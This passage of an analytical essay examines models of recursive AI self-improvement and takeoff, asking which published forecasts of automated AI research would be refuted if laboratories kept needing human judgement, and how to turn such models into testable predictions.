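Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much laboratories spend on inference for research, so they could not complete the calculation. But it can be reversed to find what share would be enough. With a return to research of 1 and a capability elasticity of 6.5, the share has to exceed 1/(6.5 × *k*), which is about 51 per cent if *k* is 0.3 and about 77 per cent if it is 0.2. If *k* is 0.15, the threshold is 103 per cent, so no share would be enough. These percentages are calculated from the published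 values and do not appear in the paper.

Wages and experiments would have to fit into whatever is left. A 2024 estimate put researchers' salaries at around a third of the cost of training a model. If people accounted for a third of all research spending, self-sustaining acceleration would be impossible with *k* at 0.2, and with *k* at 0.3 it would require experiments to take up less than 16 per cent of spending.

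The return to research matters just as much. If the return were 2.1 instead of 1, the required shares would drop to about 24, 37 and 49 per cent, and a laboratory could employ many people and still pass the threshold.

The calculation also depends heavily on the assumption about spending. A laboratory that keeps staff because the law requires it, or because its managers underrate their AI, will spend more on wages than its real need for people warrants. As AI labour gets cheaper, its share of the budget will fall if people and AI are complements and rise if they are substitutes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold in six months as a share of its research compute, but it gave no starting level, so the share may still be small.

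AI can also strengthen the loop by becoming cheaper to run, even if it becomes no more capable. Chan and colleagues report central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for the return to research in three areas of AI. If AI did all the research and nothing else limited progress, any return above 1 would produce acceleration, because doubling efficiency would double the number of automated researchers. If AI labour made up only part of research effort, and the elasticity of substitution were 1, the return multiplied by AI's share would have to exceed 1. The need for people would therefore make acceleration harder here too, but still possible. AI's share would have to exceed 83 per cent at a return of 1.2, and 53 per cent at 1.9.

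### The length of a generation

Elasticities compare one improvement with the next but don't measure how long the next one takes. In the equations behind most takeoff models, each gain feeds back immediately. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord drops that assumption in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He treats improvement as a series of steps, each with its own generation time, and proves that a finite-time singularity requires gains that add up without limit and generation times that shrink so fast that infinitely many of them fit into a finite period.

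He takes an example from Ray Solomonoff, who imagined in 1985 that computers would take over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit within four years. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but too slowly to fit infinitely many generations into a finite time, because their sum grows without limit. Even very large gains per generation cannot make up for generation times that shrink too slowly or stay fixed, but a loop that added the same modest amount each time would reach infinity if its generation time shrank fast enough.

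A human review of fixed length therefore rules out a finite-time singularity if the next generation has to wait for it. Suppose the machines' part of the work takes six months in the first generation and half as long in each later one. Infinitely many generations would fit into a year without human review. With a two-week review after each generation, the first ten take between sixteen and seventeen months, and from then on a new one arrives about every two weeks.

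That is still extremely fast. If each of those generations improved capability by 10 per cent, capability would grow about twelvefold in a year. If the percentage gain kept rising from one generation to the next, growth would be faster than exponential, but capability would never reach infinity. Ord gives the example of a system that gains the square of its current capability at every step. This leads to a singularity in the continuous equation, but with steps of fixed length it produces doubly exponential growth, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially.

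The effect is more serious if review takes longer with each generation because there is more to check. If review takes one day for the first generation, two for the second and three for the third, and so on, and the machines' own work takes no time, then 26 generations fit into the first year, 11 into the second and 9 into the third. Even if each generation improved on the last by a constant 10 per cent, the annual growth rate would fall.

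Training runs could also impose such a limit. Chan and colleagues note that they can take three months or more, and a wait for a training run enters Ord's equations in the same way as a wait for a committee. Laboratories can avoid some of this wait by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, but nobody knows how far this can go. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. He expects that growth might speed up while they are falling, continue at a fast but steady percentage rate once they stop falling, and finally level off as capability nears some upper limit. He also warns that a tenfold speedup in progress, with no further acceleration, would still fit a decade of research into each year.

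### Gains that survive the pipeline

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, brings strength and delay into one model. An improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research by some amount, the gain. Only a fraction of this survives the evaluation, integration, training and deployment that lead to the next system, and Burtsev calls that fraction operational closure. Meanwhile research gets harder as it advances, at a rate he calls frontier hardening. Together they give a reproduction number, much like the one that epidemiologists use for infections:

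reproduction number = operational closure × gain / frontier hardening

The effect of a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1, and dies away if it is below 1. Because Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, a number above 1 roughly means self-sustaining acceleration. He notes that this threshold is close to that of Cunningham and colleagues.

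A laboratory full of people can have high operational closure if they quickly recognise and use what AI contributes. Closure therefore doesn't measure how autonomous the AI is, and even a fully automated laboratory can have low closure if most of its output fails evaluation. With a gain of 3 and a hardening of 2, the reproduction number is 0.75 when closure is 0.5 and 1.2 when closure is 0.8. Good human reviewers could raise closure by that much, and improvement would then amplify itself because of people. As AI output grew, a shortage of reviewers could lower closure again and end the amplification.

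Delay determines how quickly any amplification shows. Each cycle multiplies the extra progress from an early improvement by the reproduction number *R*. When research is fast and the delay is the main limit, that extra progress grows at a rate of ln(*R*)/delay. With *R* at 1.5 and a delay of half a year, the rate is 0.81 a year, so the extra progress (not capability as a whole) doubles in about 10 months. If human review lengthened the delay to a year, doubling would take between 20 and 21 months, but *R* would still be 1.5.

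Burtsev compares several scenarios that differ only in the gain. All have a half-year delay, a closure that starts at 0.5 and rises with capability, and a fixed upper limit on what current methods can achieve. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means reaching half of that limit, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) means reaching 80 per cent. The times are in years from 2026, and the highest reproduction numbers follow from his equations.

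| Scenario | Gain | Highest reproduction number | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24.00 | 96.00 | 72.00 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.35 | 74.13 | 52.79 |
| Weak supercriticality | 3 | 1.06 | 12.90 | 24.73 | 11.83 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 2.1 | 8.40 | 11.08 | 2.69 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 5.3 | 4.50 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

In the smooth scaling scenario, the feedback brings ASI forward by about 22 years even though the reproduction number never comes near 1. With a gain of 3, the reproduction number starts at 0.75, rises barely above 1 and drops back before AGI, but the time to ASI still falls from 96 years to less than 25. Fast progress is therefore not the same as self-amplifying progress. More researchers or more computing power can also speed up development in this model without changing the reproduction number.

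None of these dates is a forecast. Burtsev chose the 24 years to match a survey in which the median expert expected AGI in 2050, and nobody has measured the gain, the closure or the hardening. The scenarios also don't specify who does the work, since the same closure could describe a laboratory with hundreds of reviewers or one with none.

A loop that spans several laboratories can cross the threshold even if none of them does alone. In another scenario, three research organisations each have a reproduction number below 1 but readily pick up one another's advances. Together they amplify improvements and get from AGI to ASI in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years for three more secretive laboratories that put in a quarter more effort. A shortage of human judgement that holds back each organisation might therefore not hold back the field.

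### Four combinations

In these models, improvement may or may not accelerate, whether it is autonomous or human-coupled. The spending calculation shows this most simply. With a return to research of 1, a capability elasticity of 6.5 and *k* of 0.3, the product of the three elasticities is 1.95 times AI's share of the research budget. The budgets below are invented, with each share assumed to reflect a real need.

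| People | Experiments | AI inference | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 80% | 1.56 | Autonomous, accelerating |
| 0% | 60% | 40% | 0.78 | Autonomous, not accelerating |
| 20% | 20% | 60% | 1.17 | Human-coupled, accelerating |
| 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.39 | Human-coupled, not accelerating |

Good had in mind improvement that is both autonomous and accelerating. Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half if AI did all the research, returns stayed between 1.2 and 1.9, and no other bottleneck appeared.

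If Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right, autonomous improvement does not accelerate in their model. AI has replaced every researcher, so removing people would not slow growth, but a fixed stock of chips does, because it limits the number of useful experiments.

A laboratory whose ten researchers each have to judge one project a day is an example of human-coupled improvement without acceleration. AI may do most of the work and get better every month, but growth can speed up only if the laboratory hires more people.

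It is less intuitive that improvement can accelerate while still depending on people. In the third budget, losing half the staff would reduce research effort by about 13 per cent, so improvement depends on people. But the product would still be 1.17, and growth would keep accelerating, though from a slower start. Tadepalli's model allows a more extreme version, in which people do a thousandth of the tasks and progress is faster than ever, but research would stop if those people stopped working.

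## Which published forecasts a need for human feedback would refute

Few forecasters state which of these four combinations they expect. Most give either a date for one milestone, such as an AI system that can train its own successor, or a factor by which research will speed up. Whether a continuing need for people would refute a forecast depends on its exact wording, and some forecasters have worded the same forecast in more than one way.

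### Good's condition

Good claimed that an intelligence explosion would follow if someone built an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity. This claim is false only if someone builds such a machine and no explosion follows.

Suppose that in 2035 AI systems do almost all AI research, but people still have to pick the research questions because the systems keep choosing dull ones. Picking questions is an intellectual activity, so these systems would not be ultraintelligent machines in Good's sense, which requires surpassing people at all such activities. His claim that an intelligence explosion would follow the first ultraintelligent machine would therefore remain untested. So would his expectation that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines.

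A machine that met Good's definition but failed to set off an intelligence explosion would refute his forecast. This could happen if ideas became harder to find, an objection Cunningham and colleagues raise. People could prevent an explosion only by withholding something other than intellectual help. For example, a government might refuse permission to build a successor, or a machine wittier than any comedian might still need a live audience to find out which jokes had gone stale. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which rules out such cases, though he may not have thought of them.

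Good also thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, in a passage that Vernor Vinge quoted in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Nobody built one, which counts against Good's timing but not against his view of what such a machine would do.

Some recent forecasts are conditional in the same way. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated a 60 per cent chance that, once AI can fully automate AI research, a software explosion would pack more than three years of progress into one year. Chan and colleagues' calculation of a tenfold speed-up within about a year and a half also starts from full automation. If AI research continues to need people, neither estimate is wrong, but both become less useful.

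### AI that trains its successor

In *Import AI 455* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the probability of "no-human-involved AI R&D" (research and development) by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent or more, and gave 30 per cent for 2027. He meant that a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, would be able to train its successor autonomously.

Clark's forecast is about what a model is "able to" do, so it would come true even if a laboratory with such a model kept people in its research for safety or because the law required it. Their presence would count against the forecast only if the AI could not do their part. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Clark imagined telling a system to make a better version of itself, after which it "just goes off and does that completely autonomously". The person who types that instruction is, strictly speaking, choosing a direction,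 but few people would call this a dependence on human feedback.

A milder need for people would not refute the forecast either. Clark leans towards the view that AI research is more like building with Lego than discovering general relativity. Researchers enlarge a system that works, fix what breaks and enlarge it again. He therefore thinks that even fairly uncreative AI could keep improving itself, though more slowly than if it had new ideas. If human ideas would restore the lost pace, that loop would be human-coupled, and Clark would still be right. He would also be right if a model trained one successor unaided but that successor could not do the same, because his forecast requires only one generation, while autonomous improvement has to continue over successive generations.

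Much of his evidence comes from tests of engineering skill. In PostTrainBench, AI agents train small language models further to improve their scores on particular tests. By April 2026 the best agents scored 25 to 28 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for versions made by human experts. On another task, speeding up a small model's training, Claude models improved from a 2.9-fold speed-up in May 2025 to a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A human researcher would need an estimated four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. A program can calculate both scores, so neither test shows whether AI can manage without human judgement where no such score exists. Clark found much weaker evidence of original ideas from AI, which is why he did not give 2027 a higher probability.

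If 2028 ends without such a system, Clark would conclude that current methods have some fundamental deficiency and that further progress requires human invention. A missed date would not justify so strong a conclusion, because laboratories might also miss it if chips ran short or if they paused risky training. A continued need for human ideas in 2028 would refute the forecast, but a missed date alone would not prove that AI needed them.

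Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made a less definite forecast in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that AI development may be only one to two years from the point where "the current generation of AI autonomously builds the next". Axios covered the essay on 26 January 2026, so the two years end in January 2028.

If people are still indispensable then, Amodei can fairly reply that he wrote "may". He also saw a "decent chance" of powerful AI within one to two years, and a "very strong chance" within the next few. By powerful AI he means a system that is smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work alone for weeks, asking for clarification where necessary. A need for human judgement that lasted into the 2030s would count heavily against the "very strong chance", but he gave no numerical probability, so nobody can calculate how heavily.

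Amodei made a bolder claim. He wrote that if the exponential growth in AI's abilities continues, it "cannot possibly be more than a few years" before AI beats people at essentially everything. He would be wrong if the measured growth continued into the 2030s and laboratories still depended on people to choose what to study.

He also predicted that the loop would accelerate rapidly in the coming months and years. That prediction doesn't depend on people leaving the loop, since by his account AI was already speeding up Anthropic's work substantially while the company still employed many people.

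In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Favaro and Clark wrote that AI capable of developing its own successor could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for, but they gave no date. The fact that AI still needs people in 2026 therefore cannot refute their forecast. If AI still needs people in 2030, that won't refute it either. Only a reason to think AI could never do without people would contradict a forecast that it eventually will. Even that would not quite refute Favaro and Clark, who added that the outcome was not inevitable.

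### Does OpenAI's automated researcher leave people in charge?

OpenAI's target date is March 2028, but its descriptions of what should exist by then have varied. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, presented a roadmap to a fully autonomous AI researcher that could run independent research projects. Sam Altman, the chief executive, warned that the company might totally fail to achieve this.

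By June 2026 the goal sounded more modest. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote that by March 2028 AI systems might do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research "in tandem with our own researchers". They did not want to automate everything, and they expected people to keep deciding what is worth doing. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published that September, OpenAI again aimed for a researcher that could work under human supervision. Two days later, Fortune (2026) described the same goal as a system that could set its own research questions, a description that does not appear in OpenAI's post.

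The differences affect what would count as a failure. If AI in March 2028 still cannot finish a project without a person correcting it along the way, the fully autonomous researcher of the original roadmap does not exist. If it can finish projects but cannot think of worthwhile questions, that researcher arguably does exist, but the one Fortune described does not. Neither case contradicts the June version, in which people and AI work together.

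The June version would be hard to refute, because Altman and Pachocki did not specify how large a "significant fraction" is or how to measure it. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (eight-hour days of AI agents' running time) for every workday of human labour. AI was therefore already doing most of the work if measured by running time, though the fraction might be close to zero if measured by central ideas.

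OpenAI has given two kinds of reason for keeping people involved, so supervision in 2028 would not show whether the AI needed it. The company admits that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, which is a reason to supervise AI however capable it is. It has also found that its agents often need help. When agents successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, people had intervened at least once in more than half of them. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote.

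OpenAI's date is also a goal, which is not quite a forecast. A runner may aim to finish a marathon in under three hours while thinking her chance is one in five. If she takes three and a half, she has missed her target but hasn't made a false prediction.

### Forecasts of speed

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, follows a fictional AI company month by month. Its AI becomes a superhuman coder in March 2027, a superhuman AI researcher in August, and superintelligent by the end of the year. In June 2027, the AI makes a week's worth of progress each night, and most of the staff can no longer contribute anything useful. The best researchers still can, because the AI has not fully matched their "research taste", the ability to judge which experiments are worth running.

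For those few months, improvement in the scenario accelerates even though it still depends on people. Real laboratories would therefore be on schedule if they still needed human taste in June 2027, but if they still needed it in December, they would not have built the superhuman researcher on time, and the scenario's dates would be wrong.

That would not refute all of its authors' later forecasts. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, replaced its model in December 2025 and moved its median dates for automated coding later, to around 2030. In spring 2026 it moved them earlier again. A median is the date by which a forecaster thinks an event has a 50 per cent chance of having happened, so the forecaster considered it quite likely that people would still be needed a year after that date. If people were still needed ten years after it, that would be stronger evidence against the forecast.

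*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Tom Davidson, 2023) gives a median estimate of about three years for takeoff. The period starts whenever AI can readily do 20 per cent of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and ends when it can do all of them. If people were permanently needed for 1 per cent of tasks, takeoff in this sense would never finish, even if AI had transformed the economy by the time it could do the other 99 per cent. A small permanent need for people would therefore count against the estimate more than a large need that disappeared within a few years.

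In a 2025 pilot study run with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR asked AI experts and experienced forecasters how likely AI progress was to triple its pace by 2029. Most thought it possible but unlikely. The question was only about pace, so the answer could be yes even if researchers were still choosing every experiment in 2029. A need for people would rule out the tripling only if it kept the speed-up below threefold.

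When people and AI work in turn, the time people take limits the speed-up. If the human part takes a third of the time at the outset and never gets quicker, even infinitely fast AI can only triple the pace. The takeoff forecast behind *AI 2027* assigns a fivefold speed-up to the superhuman coder, which requires the human part to take less than a fifth of the original time. The 25-fold speed-up it assigns to the superhuman researcher requires the human part to take less than 4 per cent. A need for human review that barely affects a forecast of tripled progress could therefore refute a forecast of a 25-fold speed-up. These limits are looser if people and AI can work at the same time, or if a laboratory hires more people.

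Chan and colleagues, including Clark, Pachocki and Davidson, report that tentative extrapolations of recent trends suggest that by mid-2028 AI will automate AI research projects that last months. A need for human correction every few days would contradict this forecast. The forecast is still compatible with a need for human direction between projects, such as deciding which one to start.

Definitions of "intelligence explosion" also differ on whether the process can still need people. Chan and colleagues use the phrase for any dramatic AI-driven acceleration that packs years of advances into months or less. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, gave the 25 researchers they interviewed a narrower definition, in which the process eventually "no longer requires human intervention". Suppose AI packed ten years of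 progress into one, but only while six people kept choosing the experiments. Chan and colleagues could call that an intelligence explosion, but it would not meet the interviewers' definition until the process could continue without those six people. One interviewee, a professor, expected that once people became the bottleneck, companies would try to get rid of them "by all means".

### A singularity within six years

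*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector raises productivity in others, and higher output pays for more research. When AI did all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, the simulated economy reached a singularity within six years.

The six years begin when AI has already taken over all software research. The model does not predict when that will happen, so its result is not a forecast for 2032. If software research still needs people, the simulation's starting condition is unmet, as is Good's. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues describe their findings in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* as "a statement about possibility" and point out that the six-year figure leaves out bottlenecks.

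In another of their results, people keep a much larger role. If AI takes over the same share of tasks in every sector, growth becomes explosive once that share reaches only 13 per cent, with people still doing the other 87 per cent. They find that 8 per cent would be enough to double the economy's long-run growth. Automating a task in computer hardware research does about ten times as much to bring the explosion closer as automating one in the production of final goods.

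A need for people could contradict this result only if it becomes more constraining as AI becomes more plentiful. The 13 per cent figure is based on an assumed elasticity of substitution between tasks of exactly 1, which means a shortage of people puts no ceiling on output. If the tasks are complements, the acceleration can fade.

Davidson and his co-authors believe that such bottlenecks are important, but they show that growth can still be explosive if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. They leave open how quickly it will. Refuting the 13 per cent threshold would therefore require showing that the remaining human tasks hold back the rest and that automation is too slow to compensate.

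The singularity itself is easier to rule out. According to Ord's argument about generation times, a human review of fixed length in every generation would prevent it. But even without a singularity, six years of astonishing economic growth would confirm most of what readers take from the simulation.

### Lambert's lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert expects people to remain a bottleneck. In *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects, he lists three assumptions behind fast takeoff: that models can keep improving themselves, that each improvement is bigger than the last, and that the loop runs without losing efficiency. He thinks friction will break all three. He expects AI to become central to AI development, but thinks that in hindsight the trend will look more like a straight line than an exponential curve.

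Some of the friction Lambert describes comes from people's limited attention. A researcher can usefully direct three or four AI agents, and a few researchers can direct 30 or 40, but hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks for agents every day. The agents also tend to produce similar ideas because they are copies of similar models, so each extra agent adds less. Lambert expects the final bottleneck to be the intuition of the best few researchers and the time experiments take.

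Lambert also doubts that agents can do the most difficult part of the job. They are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, but leading researchers have to improve many things at once without making any of them worse. Most of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance. Lambert argues that even if AI learned to do this, managers would still decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of computing power, which would slow progress slightly however good the models became.

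Evidence that AI improvement still needs people would support Lambert's claims about human intuition and supervision, but not his claim that progress is roughly linear, because improvement that depends on people can still accelerate. METR found progress speeding up at Anthropic while people still controlled the research, which fits poorly with his forecast. One such year does not refute him, because he expected 2026 to feel like a huge step before growth settled down. Two or three more such years would be hard to reconcile with linear progress.

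He could also be right that progress will stay linear but wrong that people will still be needed. If AI replaced every researcher and slow experiments kept progress linear, the lack of a fast takeoff would have nothing to do with human feedback.

### The forecasts compared

The table shows what would follow if AI continued to need people's contribution. For forecasts with a deadline, "contradicted outright" assumes that AI still needs people when the deadline arrives.

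| Forecast | What would happen | When | Effect of a need for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | A frontier model can train its successor with no people involved | End of 2028 | Contradicted outright |
| OpenAI's original roadmap, as reported by The Decoder | AI runs research projects autonomously | March 2028 | Contradicted outright if the projects need human help |
| *AI 2027*, taken as a dated scenario | AI outperforms the best human AI researchers | August 2027 | Contradicted outright |
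| AI Futures Project's later medians | AI automates coding, then research | Coding around 2030 | Contradicted only if the need is lasting |
| Amodei | AI autonomously builds the next generation | Perhaps by January 2028 | Contradicted only if the need is lasting |
| Davidson's 2023 estimate | AI goes from 20 to 100 per cent of cognitive tasks | Over about three years | Contradicted only if the need is lasting |
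| METR's pilot study | AI progress triples its pace | By 2029 | Contradicted only if the need is strong |
| Davidson and colleagues, 13 per cent threshold | Growth becomes explosive with people doing most tasks | No date | Contradicted only if the need is strong |
| Davidson and colleagues, simulation | A singularity follows full automation of software research | Within six years of automation | Unaffected, because untested |
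| Good | An explosion follows the first ultraintelligent machine | No date | Unaffected, because untested |
| Altman and Pachocki | AI does much of OpenAI's research alongside people | March 2028 | Unaffected |
| Interconnects (Lambert) | Friction, including human supervision, keeps progress roughly linear | The next few years | Supported in part |

The forecasts in the first three rows are the easiest to refute because they combine a date with a claim that AI can do without people. Observations from 2026 cannot settle them, since all three dates are still in the future. The forecasts of speed further down the table could still hold if people stay involved, and some could come true because of that involvement.

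### When a 60 per cent forecast fails

Clark gave a chance of up to 40 per cent that the system he forecast would not exist at the end of 2028.

The Brier score, or squared error, is a common way to score such forecasts. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. Clark's forecast of 60 per cent would score 0.4², or 0.16, if the event happens and 0.6², or 0.36, if it does not. Someone with no knowledge who said 50 per cent would score 0.25 either way, so Clark would beat that score by 0.09 if the event happens and fall short of it by 0.11 if it does not.

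A single outcome does provide some evidence. Clark's forecast implied a 40 per cent chance of failure. If a sceptic had put that chance at 90 per cent, a failure would favour the sceptic by a likelihood ratio of 2.25. A reader who had thought the two equally likely to be right would then give the sceptic about a 69 per cent chance of being right. A success would be stronger evidence, favouring Clark by 6 to 1 and raising his chance to about 86 per cent.

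Readers can also check Clark's two probabilities against each other before 2028 is over. If the 30 per cent covers the period to the end of 2027, the other 30 points of his 60 fall in 2028. If 2027 ends without such a system, those 30 points are out of a remaining 70, which implies a probability of about 43 per cent for 2028. If he still says 60 per cent in January 2028, it would be fair to ask what new evidence raised his estimate.

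Testing a forecaster properly requires a record of many forecasts. If someone makes twenty forecasts at 60 per cent, about twelve should come true. If the probabilities were right and the events independent, five or fewer would come true only about once in 600 such sets, so a record that poor would be strong evidence of overconfidence.

Forecasts about AI research are rarely independent, however. Twenty predictions that AI will soon choose its own experiments, write its own evaluations, train its own successor and so on might all fail because AI lacked the same kind of judgement, which would be closer to one failure than to twenty. A more informative record would contain forecasts about different parts of the process with deadlines months apart, so that a forecaster could be wrong about one and right about the next.

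## How to turn a takeoff model into a prediction that can fail

Clark named an event, a date and a probability, so his forecast can be graded with a Brier score. Takeoff models often come without any of these. Cunningham and colleagues derived a condition for self-sustaining acceleration, but a condition doesn't include a date by which it will be met. Anyone who wants to test it has to add the missing details before the results come in.

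This takes five steps:

1. Choose the quantity on which the model's conclusion depends.
2. Name something measurable that can stand in for it.
3. List the auxiliary assumptions, meaning whatever else must be true for the measurement to bear on the conclusion.
4. Set a threshold and a date.
5. Say beforehand which result would count against the model.

Suppose a café owner thinks that opening on Sundays would be profitable. She can use Sunday's takings to estimate the extra profit if she assumes that ingredients cost a third of sales and that her Sunday customers would not otherwise have come on Saturday. Wages and heating cost £400 each Sunday, so she needs to take £600 to break even. If the average for June is below that, she was wrong. Without a figure fixed in advance, she could blame poor takings on the rain in June and the football in July.

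### The 15 per cent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues' condition for takeoff depends mainly on how much research effort rises with AI capability, and the threshold is about 15 per cent (1/6.5) per ECI point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching models had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

Nobody has published that measurement. As a stand-in, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in Anthropic's system card (the document that reports a model's tests) for Claude Mythos Preview. Engineers there reported a fourfold uplift, meaning that they thought they got four times as much done with Claude as without it. In February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, there was no conclusive evidence of any uplift. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than that model. Because gains compound, the gain per point is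 the natural logarithm of the total gain divided by the number of points:

ln(4)/16 ≈ 0.087

That is about 9 per cent per point, well short of the 15 per cent needed for acceleration. With a return to research of 1, multiplying the rate per point by the capability elasticity of 6.5 gives a loop strength of 0.56, and acceleration requires more than 1. The uplift over the same 16 points would have to be nearly twelvefold to reach that threshold.

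This comparison relies on several assumptions. The fourfold uplift comes from people using Mythos Preview, but the 16-point lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet is that of Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview's lead were 20 points, the gain per point would be 7 per cent instead of 9. The calculation also averages the gain over more than a year, although the condition concerns the latest point. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, so its recent value could be above 15 per cent even if the average is 9.

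Another assumption is that better algorithms help even if training compute stays fixed. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which new algorithms only help at larger scales, so capability stalls without more compute, however productive researchers become. They add that laboratories may have found such algorithms because they were scaling up, and that AI told to improve itself on fixed hardware might look for different ones. The threshold also leaves out the revenue that better AI earns, which buys more chips. With that loop included, progress could accelerate at a gain below 15 per cent.

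The paper sets no date, so a tester has to choose one. The tester could predict, for example, that the average gain per ECI point across Anthropic's releases in 2027 will exceed 15 per cent. A result of 8 per cent would count against the belief that the loop would be sustaining its own acceleration by then, but not against the model, which allows for either result. Testing the model also requires measuring the pace of progress. If the gain stayed above 15 per cent for two years but progress slowed as soon as a laboratory stopped adding staff and chips, either the model or one of its auxiliary assumptions would be wrong. The same would be true if the gain stayed far below 15 per cent and progress kept accelerating without extra staff or chips.

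### How easily the verdict changes

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold uplift is very likely an overestimate. A twofold uplift gives a gain of only 4 per cent per point. But a return to research above about 1.8 would put even the 9 per cent estimate over the threshold. The table shows the loop's strength for different uplifts and three published estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, assuming research effort triples every year.

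| Uplift over 16 ECI points | Gain per point | Efficiency grows 3-fold a year | 3.5-fold | 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 2.1% | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| Twofold | 4.3% | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| Fourfold | 8.7% | 0.56 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Twelvefold | 15.5% | 1.01 | 1.15 | 2.12 |

Cunningham and colleagues chose the threefold estimate, which covers only pretraining. The other two estimates cover all stages of training. A model's final capability arguably depends on all of those stages, so the right-hand column is hard to dismiss.

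The growth of research effort is uncertain too. Staff numbers have grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, but the growth of total effort depends on how laboratories divide their spending. If effort had only doubled each year while efficiency tripled, the return would be about 1.6 and the threshold would fall below 10 per cent, very close to the estimate. In a note about the paper, Cunningham and Whitfill of METR call the calibration "very loose". The investment firm Paradigm has made a web game based on the paper, *RSI Simulator*, which comes with a tool that lets readers change the elasticities.

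### Why self-reported uplift is a weak stand-in

People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19 per cent longer to finish tasks when they used AI. In a follow-up that METR (2026) reported in February, some of the same developers took 18 per cent less time with AI, and newly recruited developers took 4 per cent less. Both uncertainty ranges included no speed-up. The true effect may be much larger, because some of the developers and tasks that stood to gain most never entered the experiment. Some developers reported very high speed-ups, but METR had already found such reports unreliable. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assessed a risk report by Anthropic, raised the same problem with staff surveys.

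By October 2026 the reports had become more dramatic. In informal polls, Anthropic employees with access to its best internal model estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR considered this very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and individual gains do not add up to an equal gain for the company. For example, an engineer may count all twenty charts that Claude drew in an afternoon as added output, even though two would have been enough.

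The polls can also support either verdict. A twelvefold uplift spread over 16 points just passes the test, but the internal model is newer than Opus 4.8 and probably more than 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the uplift probably fails. However, the reported figure had doubled in the months since employees used Claude Mythos 5, and that doubling would pass if the internal model and Mythos 5 were less than 4.5 points apart.

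Research needs chips as well as people, so even an accurate figure for people's productivity would overstate the effect on research. Suppose wages make up a third of research spending and the elasticity of substitution between labour and chips is 1. Making people four times as productive then raises research effort by only 59 per cent (the cube root of 4 is 1.59), and the gain per ECI point drops from 9 per cent to 3 per cent.

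The amount of code engineers produce is a more objective measure. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from this that coding agents alone give researchers an uplift of more than two. He assumed that each line of code was worth as much as before and that the code had not become more verbose, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

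The best evidence would come from an experiment in which the same researchers worked with and without AI. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR considers such a study hard to organise but extremely informative. For the 15 per cent test, the experiment should compare an older model with a newer one, because the test concerns how much each extra ECI point adds.

### What laboratories could publish

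Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies for three things above all: how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing; how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI models; and how much AI contributes directly, such as its share of technical advances. The growth of algorithmic efficiency could be the most informative, because the conclusion to draw from a fourfold uplift depends on whether that growth is threefold or tenfold. Outsiders could estimate it if companies disclosed how much computing power they had used to train each model since 2024. Figures for models of several sizes would also show whether new algorithms help only at large scale.

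The paper suggests that spending figures would be more useful if they split staff costs by seniority and between researchers and engineers, split computing costs by type of experiment, and adjusted total spending for changes in prices. That adjustment is awkward because computing gets cheaper every year while salaries don't.

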